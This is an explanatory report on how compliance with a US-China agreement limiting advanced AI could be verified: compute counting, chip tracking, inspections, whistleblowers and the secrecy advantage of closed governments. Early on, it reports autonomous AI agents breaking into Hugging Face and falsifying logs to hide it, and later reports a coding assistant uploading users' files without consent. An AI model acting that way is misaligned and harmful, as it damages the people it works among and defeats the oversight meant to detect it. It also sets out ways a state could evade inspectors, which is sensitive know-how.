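# Verifying compliance with AI agreements when governments can conceal activities from investigators

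## What an AI agreement would forbid and what inspectors would have to find

In an international agreement on advanced AI, governments would promise to restrict how they, and the companies under their laws, develop the most capable systems. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether each party keeps that promise. Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have relied on verification for decades. Their inspectors visit plants, count missiles and compare what they see with what the host country has reported. As of late November 2026, no binding agreement of this kind existed for advanced AI. Governments had held talks and made a plan for a hotline, and engineers had built small pilot systems for checking what a data centre does.

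### Why governments might want a joint limit, and why each would fear it

Some harms from AI cross borders. In July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran on OpenAI's models and tried to hide the intrusion by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report carried by VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. The article also lists help with biological weapons among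 the risks that both countries share.

A longer-range worry is that AI systems will automate AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but they are less sure how much it would speed up progress in AI capabilities or how severe the risks would be. If capabilities advanced much faster, governments would have less time to react to each new system, and a shared slowdown would give them back some of that time.

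A government that stops while its rival secretly continues loses months of progress, and may learn of the cheating only when the rival puts the results to use. A government that expects to be cheated therefore has a reason to cheat as well. The current state of the competition adds to this fear on both sides. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says that the United States has the advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. During a pause, the United States would risk losing its lead if China cheated, and China would risk losing its chance to catch up if the United States cheated. Fist and colleagues write mainly about American policy, but one of their five tests for any intervention is that it should not systematically disadvantage "more cautious labs and countries". Whether an agreement between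 rivals meets that test depends largely on verification.

### Notice, caps and halts

The mildest rule would require advance notice. A developer could train any model, provided that its government told the other parties before starting a training run above a set size. The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for companies, which must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes a computation threshold or after they learn that it will. Under an agreement between states, a government would break the rule by failing to report a large run. Inspectors would have to find large runs and check them against the notices, but they would not need to judge whether any run was dangerous.

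A cap could forbid AI development beyond a set quantity of computation or a set capability, such as the ability to carry out AI research without human direction. Inspectors can estimate computation from the machines and their running time. To check a capability, somebody has to test the model, and a government that conceals a model is unlikely to submit it for testing. Fist and colleagues favour an approach close to a capability cap. Governments would specify the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Past that point, they would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Rival states would find this rule hard to check, because inspectors would have to know what a laboratory is working on as well as how many chips it has.

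A halt forbids all frontier development for a fixed period or until the parties agree to resume it. It has some political support. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Once inspectors find a large training run, a halt leaves little to dispute, because any such run is a violation whatever its purpose. But a halt also increases the reward for cheating, because a party that cheats can gain on those that comply. And unless the halt also shuts down existing services, companies would keep running their current models for customers on chips that can also train new ones.

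### Why proposals count chips and operations

Most proposals define their limits in terms of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Inspectors would have little to count if the limits were on algorithms or data, because an algorithm can be sent by email and a dataset can be copied without removing the original. Advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and large numbers of them need a lot of electricity and cooling, which outsiders can look for.

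The usual measure of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. The size of a run is the total number of such operations:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of running time

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the numerical precision common in training. Between 2023 and January 2025, the US government set 10²⁶ FLOP as the size at which companies had to report a training run. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of their top speed, about 29,000 H100s would finish a run of that size in 100 days, and about 8,000 would finish it in a year. A government with fewer hidden chips can therefore still exceed a limit on FLOP by running them for longer, if nobody finds them in the meantime. Detection has to be timely, meaning early enough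 for the other parties to stop the violation or offset its effects.

Countries own a mixture of chips, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Nvidia's older A100 does roughly a third as many operations per second, so it counts as about a third of an H100. This convention hides some differences between chips. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 and counts as one, but its larger and faster memory means it can serve some models to users considerably faster. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the H200 is the most advanced processor that Chinese buyers can obtain under approved export licences.

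FLOP limits also become outdated as better training methods achieve the same capability with less computation. A threshold that covers dangerous models one year may not cover them a few years later unless the parties keep lowering it.

Counting the chips inside a country also doesn't cover all the computing capacity the country can use. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, a step the Chinese government opposed, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. TechRadar explains that the restrictions address Chinese organisations renting computing capacity abroad without buying the restricted hardware. The United States imposes these export controls on its own, but an agreement would have to deal with the same gap, because a party could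 keep its promise at home and train AI models in a data centre abroad.

### Checking declared sites and searching for undeclared ones

Under any of these rules, a government would declare its large data centres, and perhaps its chip plants, and open them to checks. Inspectors would then have to confirm both that these declared sites do what the government says they do and that no undeclared sites exist.

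Checking a declared site is largely an engineering problem. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published by Amodo, a hardware company that builds verification tools and so has a stake in their adoption, gives examples of claims an inspector might test: that a group of chips only runs finished models and does not train new ones, that the model on those chips is a specific one that has passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo's own pilot uses recomputation. Network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a rack of H200 servers, and a verifier can then repeat some of the declared computations to see whether the results match. If the servers had secretly done other work, the declared computations should fail to account for the traffic. The aim is to check a narrow set of claims while the host keeps its model weights (the numbers that make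 up a trained model), customer data and unrelated details of the site private.

The work is at an early stage. Amodo's pilot covers one rack, whereas a frontier data centre holds tens of thousands of chips or more. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures. These results should in time be better evidence than a developer's own account. Amodo says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most, because some of the tools serve only one claim. Engineering progress therefore depends partly on diplomats choosing a rule.

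Finding undeclared sites is a different problem from checking declared ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. A government declares ten data centres, and inspectors visit all ten and find that everything matches. They know that this part of their job is finished. But the country also has 5,000 other buildings with enough space and electricity for a forbidden training run, and the inspectors put the chance that one of them houses a hidden project at 20 per cent. They can visit 200 buildings a year, so if the project exists, a year of random visits has a 4 per cent chance of finding it. If they find nothing, which is by far the most likely result, their estimate should fall only from 20 per cent to about 19.4 per cent.

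Now suppose that satellite images, chip sales records and informants reduce the list to 400 buildings, and that a hidden project, if there is one, must be among them. The same 200 visits have an even chance of finding it, and if they find nothing in a year, the estimated probability that a hidden project exists falls to about 11 per cent. Most of the improvement comes from the leads. Equipment at the ten declared sites could supply such leads only indirectly, by showing that the country has declared fewer chips than it is thought to have acquired. Amodo similarly says that technical tools should work alongside intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

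At least 399 of those 400 buildings contain no hidden project. Some will be military bases or factories with trade secrets, and an honest government may refuse entry to them for reasons unrelated to AI. Inspectors would need the right to carry out challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to any suspect site, even one the government has not declared. They would also need some way of telling whether a government that refuses entry is hiding a project.

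### Where diplomacy stood in November 2026

No government had yet committed to a rule that would need this kind of checking. Much of the public pressure came from inside the industry. On July 28, 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodo describes it as a request that the US government support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, while Fist and colleagues describe it as a call for governments to pace frontier development. These requests differ, since a government can pay for tools without accepting any limit. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

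Washington and Beijing had just held their first AI dialogue when *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) appeared in Fortune on September 24. That same day, before his summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump played down the prospects for guardrails, saying that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The summit nevertheless produced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and an agreement to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to matching statements from the two governments quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026).

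An incident channel is similar to a notice rule but requires less. Each side would tell the other about an accident after it had happened, and neither would check whether the other had failed to report one. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Fist and colleagues note that the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

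The two presidents next met on November 19 in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump told leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Anews, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and to keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

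A day later, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to establish "joint guardrails" on AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not say what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump may object to a global regulator but accept a deal between two governments, which would make the announcement compatible with the speech in Shenzhen, though this is a guess without more details.

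Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is the closest the talks came to a substantive rule, but no written statement released after the meeting includes it, VOA reports. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, TechRadar reports, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

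Specialists who follow the talks expect little more for now. McGuire thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

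## The case that large violations can be found

The researchers who believe that inspectors could catch a serious violation assume that leaders fear advanced AI enough to accept intrusive checks, an assumption that the talks of 2026 did not support. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume strong political will, but also that the likely cheater is a rich and competent state. They wrote the report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. In a later post on covert projects, MIRI mainly considers whether the checks would work once governments had adopted them.

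In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND and others, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could eventually become confident in checking rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They limit their claim to violations on this scale. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, estimates that data centres could be checked within roughly a few years of serious effort, provided that governments install purpose-built monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust to run private computations.

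### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors look for data centres but concentrate on tracking chips, which they expect to be more reliable. Random visits to thousands of buildings would find little. Even a big covert data centre may be hard to spot, and a developer can increasingly split one training run among many data centres, so no single building has to look large. Chips are also more closely tied than buildings to the activity that an agreement would restrict, and their supply chain is narrow enough to watch.

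Inspectors establish where each chip is on a starting date, using government declarations and their own counts, or record the chip as it leaves the plant, and they monitor it from then on. If they can't find all the chips a country should have according to these records, they have a reason to search, although they can't tell from the records alone where to look.

A very simple way to keep chips under watch is for inspectors to count those in a data centre and install cameras to make sure that none leave. MIRI's *Summary* of the catalogue, from March 2026, says governments could begin this almost immediately with current technology, if they let inspectors in.

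A chip could also report its position, which would spare the host country some of those visits. Servers in known places send the chip a signal and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. But the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and a government that extracts the key can have another machine answer in the chip's place. MIRI says the security of current chips would not stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this.

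### From the chip plant to the buyer

Only a few companies hold the production records that show how many advanced chips exist. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, attributes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips to one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. MIRI adds that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced ones, and that two or three companies make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Inspectors could therefore compare one company's records with another's and ask for an explanation if, for example, memory makers had shipped parts for more chips than the chip plants reported.

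These records are weakest where the whole supply chain lies inside one country. MIRI acknowledges that China's emerging domestic supply chain already produces some notable AI chips. When Chinese companies design, make and sell a chip at home, the main records come from firms under the authority of the government that inspectors want to check.

Counts inside the plants would reduce that dependence. MIRI suggests video cameras and manual spot checks, in which inspectors count components at several stages of production and confirm that the numbers match. Inspectors would also have to see the rejects destroyed. Otherwise, if a plant makes a million processors a year and 20 per cent fail their tests, a manager could report a failure rate of 22 per cent and divert 20,000 working processors without leaving a gap in the totals. Counting would also miss chips that left the plant before the inspectors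 arrived and chips made at plants they do not know about.

For those older chips, inspectors would turn to sales records, but a record may name only the first buyer. A distributor can resell chips, and a smuggler can supply a false destination. A government that expected an agreement could also set chips aside before anyone made an inventory. MIRI also considers a government buying large numbers of gaming graphics cards and modifying them for AI work, but thinks inspectors would very likely notice purchases on that scale.

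A cluster of chips also needs network switches, cooling equipment and electrical transformers, so auditors can fill some of the gaps by asking the makers of this equipment where they sent it. However, ordinary data centres buy much the same equipment, so a large order is weak evidence of a violation by itself. A government can also hide the final destination by ordering through its army or a state-owned firm.

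### Looking for the site and the people who know about it

Some methods of detecting violations require little or no help from the suspected country. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls these national technical means and separates them from methods that need the country's approval. Satellites are the best-known example. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images as an independent check on very large data centres, because companies' own publications are not enough to rely on. Photographs can show construction, cooling equipment and power lines, and thermal images can show whether a site is running, since nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat.

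Neither kind of image shows what the chips are computing. A government can also put the chips underground, inside an existing factory, or in several smaller buildings. For this sort of reason, Baker and colleagues regard satellite images as less robust than the main methods they propose, and class them as a supplement.

Electricity records can reveal a site that looks unremarkable from above. With servers and cooling included, an H100 draws very roughly 1.4 kilowatts. Completing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s and about 40 megawatts. Completing it in a year would take about 8,000 H100s and about 11 megawatts, which is within the range of a single large factory, so a slower run is harder to find by its power use. A government can also alter the records if it controls the grid, or keep the power use out of them by generating the electricity on site.

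People can report things that no instrument would pick up, such as the purpose of a building. Interviewers could question engineers separately and look for inconsistencies in their accounts. Baker and colleagues say the value of interviews depends on whether accomplices can lie without giving themselves away. They mention that better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

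Whistleblower programmes let staff come forward on their own, and their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. In a project with 500 staff, if each person has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of informing on it and all decide independently, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 92 per cent. With 50 staff, it is about 22 per cent. A government would choose people it trusted and threaten those who talked, so the true chances could be much lower.

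### Baker and colleagues' six layers

None of these sources alone would satisfy a suspicious government. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six "layers", each of which, once fully built, should be able to verify compliance without the others. The layers cover both the uses a government has declared and those it has not.

| Layer | What it observes | Main weakness | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
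| Security features built into AI chips | Traces of each chip's activity, for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems and suppliers that one side may not trust | Common in some forms for ordinary cybersecurity, but not yet secure enough for this use |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, for comparison with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips | Early pilots |
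| Analog sensors | Physical signs such as power use, for comparison with declared work that trusted computers can repeat | Unsolved technical problems and the need for separate trusted computers | Research |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know and choose to report | Depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices | Ready to set up |
| Interviews of personnel | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Depends on how well accomplices lie | Possible with little preparation |
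| National intelligence activities | Human sources, intercepted signals and computer systems | More adversarial, and hard for third parties to check | In use, for national purposes |

Only intelligence work exists today in roughly the required form. Whistleblower programmes and interviews have precedents in other fields, and governments could organise them quickly. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. Amodo's pilot of network taps on one rack is a step towards that progress.

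The claim that each layer could work alone is therefore a judgement about designs that are mostly untested at full scale. Baker and colleagues based their working paper on published research and 18 expert interviews, and it had not been formally peer reviewed. The claim is also harder to accept for hidden sites than for declared ones. A tap or sensor reads only the chips next to it, so it can reveal little about a hidden cluster unless inspectors had already brought those chips under monitoring, ideally at the chip factory.

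At a known data centre, the devices would support what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips did, and inspectors check parts of it, for example by rerunning computations on trusted machines. They then calculate whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a violation.

A site with 20,000 H100s has 43.2 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If inspectors can confirm how 40 million of them were used, 3.2 million remain unconfirmed. At 40 per cent of the chips' top speed, those hours amount to about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is too little to complete a run that breaks a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, but enough to complete four that break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Whether the inspectors' instruments are good enough therefore depends on the cap in the agreement.

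Scher and Thiergart's catalogue includes a cruder method that needs no access to code. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and sharply limit the data that can pass between the groups. Each group could still answer users' questions, because text needs little bandwidth. Large training runs need much more communication among chips and would become inefficient. This method would require inspectors on site but, in their view, only minor changes to existing technology. MIRI mentions the even simpler option of switching the chips off and verifying that they have no power, though the chips could then do no useful work.

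The optimists' best answer to the objection that the technology isn't ready is probably that access can often substitute for it. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the vast majority of the methods in their catalogue need years of research and development, but they argue that the more freely inspectors can enter a site, the less they need sophisticated devices. The difficulty then becomes getting governments to grant that access rather than developing the technology.

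### How much six layers could catch together

Weak methods can be strong in combination. Suppose that each of the six layers has a 30 per cent chance of catching a particular hidden project in time, and that the layers succeed or fail independently. Each layer misses the project 70 per cent of the time. The probability that all six miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent, so the probability that at least one catches it is:

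1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88

These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured how often any of the layers would succeed. The 88 per cent also depends heavily on the layers being independent. Baker and colleagues call them "largely independent", and in one respect they are, because a flaw in a network tap doesn't make an engineer less likely to report cheating. But a government can choose a way of cheating that defeats several layers at once. If it staffs a small project with trusted officers on a closed military base, it weakens whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence. If that disables all three personnel layers and leaves the three technical ones unaffected, the combined chance falls to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If the project also uses chips that were never monitored, the technical layers may contribute almost nothing.

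An average detection rate can hide large differences between governments. If half of all cheating governments were clumsy, with a 55 per cent chance of being caught by each layer, and half were skilled, with only a 5 per cent chance, the average per layer would still be 30 per cent. Six layers would catch more than 99 per cent of the clumsy governments but only about 26 per cent of the skilled ones, for an overall rate of 63 per cent. An agreement among major powers has to work against governments with experienced security services, so the 26 per cent may be the more relevant figure.

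Additional layers also produce more false alarms. If each one has a 3 per cent chance of wrongly implicating an honest government, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm from six layers is about 17 per cent. Inspectors could require two layers to agree before making an accusation. If each layer has a 30 per cent chance of detecting a real project, as before, that would lower the chance of catching one from 88 to about 58 per cent. It would be more practical for inspectors to respond to a single alarm with a closer look, such as a challenge inspection, and make an accusation only if they then find evidence of a violation.

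### Plan A and the mutually audited sites

*AI 2040: Plan A* gives the most detailed account of how two rivals might carry out such checks. Published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, it is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group says the scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan's design in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

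The two governments would first take joint control of new chips. They would tell the few companies that design and make chips to sell only to licensed customers, and each government would send auditors to the plants to check. They would also locate the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres too large to hide easily, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, but a government might use the remaining 1.5 per cent in secret.

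The governments would then move the chips they had found into licensed data centres, which the plan calls "whitesites". Auditors from the other country would install monitoring equipment there and check that nobody had tampered with it. New chips would go straight from the plant to a whitesite, with auditors at both ends. Consolidation would make the search for a hidden project easier, because a large cluster of AI chips anywhere else would itself be a violation, and inspectors would not have to establish what it had been computing.

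Plan A would let companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models at the whitesites, up to a ceiling on capabilities that both governments would raise at the same time. Each country would regulate its own companies and the others would verify the results, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan. They put the initial cost of the monitoring hardware in the single-digit billions, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre. These sums would be small compared with the industry's spending on chips. But a moving ceiling would give auditors more work than a halt, because they would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden training at the same site.

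Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. But Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own assessment lists many essential systems as missing, and that core work on physical inspection, reliable reporting and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. Both accounts can be right if a well-funded effort would need one or two years and no such effort is under way. In that case, an agreement signed in a crisis would have to rely on human inspectors, cameras and intelligence for its first year or two.

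Friedman also disputes Alexander's description of the deal as "trustless", meaning that it would hold even if each side expected the other to cheat. The parties would still have to trust the initial count of chips, the monitoring hardware and the rules for classifying what it records. The initial count seems the most serious problem. The 98.5 per cent figure is a forecast about a search that nobody has carried out, and investigators can calculate what share of the chips they have found only if they know the total. If a government had acquired chips that appear in no company's records, the search could miss all of them and still seem almost complete.

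### Why MIRI would inspect research as well

MIRI's proposed agreement sets stricter limits and asks inspectors to examine research as well as chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would require neither. Some existing models exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. The paper estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

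The draft would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no private individuals. At 40 per cent of top speed, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴, so a single cluster just under the limit could not complete a forbidden run in any useful time. Because many such clusters working together could, the draft also forbids owners to link small clusters or rotate chips among sites to avoid monitoring. Governments would have 120 days to find and register everything above the limit.

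Scher and colleagues would locate the chips by combining most of the methods described above, including supply-chain tracking, power monitoring, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. Intelligence agencies and domestic police would cooperate on the search. MIRI expects this to find the vast majority of existing chips and almost all new ones, but says the search would miss some.

Chip limits become weaker as algorithms improve. Historical estimates suggest that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen by about a factor of three per year. If that continued for four years, a capability that once required 10²⁴ FLOP would require little more than 10²². MIRI also cites, with many caveats, early research on where such improvements come from. About two thirds of the recent innovations in that research needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide, so chip controls alone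 would have prevented only about a third of them. However, researchers often have to test a promising idea at large scale before they know whether it works.

Anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would give the code to inspectors, who would check, probably with automated tools, that it used only techniques on a whitelist. The list would initially include all the major known methods. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. A hidden project could still invent new algorithms and try them on its own chips, but it could not test them at scale on monitored chips without revealing them to inspectors.

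MIRI would also place auditors inside the organisations that used to do frontier research. In its example, OpenAI becomes a company that only builds products from existing models, and the United States and China each keep a few auditors there to confirm it. The precedent is the American nuclear industry, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every power plant. MIRI thinks the number of people to watch may be manageable, because the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress at the frontier. The post's gut estimate is that without the top 500 researchers, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate.

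Auditors who understand the research well enough to police it may also learn from it. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed stationing Chinese officials and researchers permanently in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another participant replied that if a laboratory discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would learn of it, and each could secretly use it on a modest number of chips. Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress, but it doesn't restrict what researchers may tell one another. A supporter of that choice argued in the same discussion that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI.

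The research rules are the least finished part of MIRI's proposal. They would restrict work that makes AI systems more capable or efficient, and work that undermines verification. But MIRI says it does not yet have a "good, specific, and operationalized definition" of restricted research and has not settled on a general approach to verifying the restrictions. Engineers at a company that only sells products would still look for ways to make its models cheaper to run, and their methods might also make training more efficient. Without a definition, an auditor could not tell whether to report those methods.

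The plan to watch a few hundred experts also assumes that people still do most of the research. MIRI expects verification to become harder once AI systems can do the research themselves, and gives this as one of its main reasons for wanting an agreement soon. A government with automated researchers would need fewer human accomplices, so there would be fewer people for inspectors to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers.

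## The case that secrecy favours closed governments

Inspectors would learn more from whistleblowers, leaks and frank interviews in some countries than in others. Critics of an AI agreement argue that, because of this difference, the United States and China could sign the same text and only the United States would end up obeying it.

The Dossier's newsletter article *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* responds bluntly to *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter of July 2026. It calls a pacing agreement with China "unverifiable by its nature" and says that in practice such an agreement "slows down exactly one country: ours". David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, takes much the same position and has far more influence. According to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends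 on Cooperation* (2026), he told Fox News that nobody could check whether China kept its promises on AI, and that the Cold War with the Soviet Union had been different. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said.

Critics often mix this argument with others. In a post quoted in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, Sacks says China is "very unlikely to join a global agreement". If it didn't join, there would be nothing to verify. Kat Cammack, a Republican member of the House of Representatives quoted in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, says Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down". Her warning is about American regulation and applies with or without a pact. The Dossier's comparison with the Paris climate agreement isn't about secrecy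 either. By The Dossier's own account, the United States promised immediate cuts while China promised only that its emissions would peak around 2030, so China had no need to cheat.

Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* presents a satirical dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a mutual, monitored pause and an opponent keeps objecting to a unilateral one. The satire is fair to some critics, but it doesn't address the better argument that a pact can formally apply to both sides and still bind only the one that expects to be caught breaking it.

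### Two different advantages

A government can cheat at a single hidden site, which inspectors must search the whole country to find. The Dossier alludes to this when it mentions China's "giant land mass and 1.5 billion citizens". But any government that cheats has this advantage, whether it is open or closed. The United States is about as large as China and has more data centres among which it could hide another.

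A closed government's second advantage is that it can silence the people and control the records that would expose it. An American president who wanted to run a forbidden project would have to expect an engineer, a reporter or a member of Congress to reveal it eventually. China's leaders would have less reason to fear exposure, even if they were just as honest as Americans.

The second advantage also makes an absence of leaks hard to interpret. Suppose inspectors start out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that each country has a hidden project. Suppose also that an American project would have a 60 per cent chance of leaking within a year and a Chinese one only a 10 per cent chance. If a year passes without a leak, the inspectors' estimate should fall to about 9 per cent for the United States but only to about 18 per cent for China. These figures are invented, but the problem would arise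 whenever one country's projects are more likely to leak than the other's. It would also hurt an honest Chinese government, because the absence of leaks would do little to clear it.

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust, but that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. In this example, China might have that confidence after a quiet year, but the United States might not.

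### How a secret would get out

In May 2026, the New York Times reported, citing current and former officials, that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for advanced chips for the spy agencies (reprinted in the Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, 2026). A White House spokesman complained about leaks but did not deny the request. It is hard to imagine a Chinese newspaper printing an equivalent story about the Ministry of State Security. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, describes a well-documented decline under Xi in public information about emergencies. Colville is an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that the Australian government founded.

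Chinese citizens can still expose a company. In September 2026, developers noticed that ZCode, a coding assistant made by the Beijing company Z.ai, was uploading their files to a cloud service without their consent. They posted about it, the South China Morning Post picked up the story, and Z.ai apologised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devs say Chinese AI company silently uploaded hundreds of megabytes*. But the developers could catch ZCode because it ran on their own computers, and a hidden project would have no customers who could expose it this way.

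*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records of the US military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which The Intercept, an American news site, sued to obtain. China also has rules on open government information, but its courts answer to the Communist Party, so a plaintiff there would have little hope of obtaining anything the leadership wanted to keep secret. American agencies can lawfully withhold classified records too, so a lawsuit is more likely to reveal an ordinary contract than a hidden project.

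**Legislators.** Congress had to approve the $9 billion, so people outside the administration would learn of it even without a leak. China's National People's Congress also votes on budgets but has never rejected one. Foreign legislators can sometimes question American companies. Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, a shorter version of Colville's article, describes a livestreamed parliamentary inquiry in Sydney where OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised for the company's handling of agents that had entered Australian government websites. He conceded that OpenAI should have told the Australian government sooner.

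**Company disclosure.** OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of security incidents involving their agents in 2026, although no general federal law required them to. The companies were not always prompt, and Colville points out that the public first heard of the July break-in at Hugging Face from the victim. In China, rules from 2025 require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so both the developer and the victim might stay silent.

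Z.ai also used to keep a public list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found. It took the list down and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. Colville sees this as a sign that such disclosures depend on the government, though the company may have had its own reasons.

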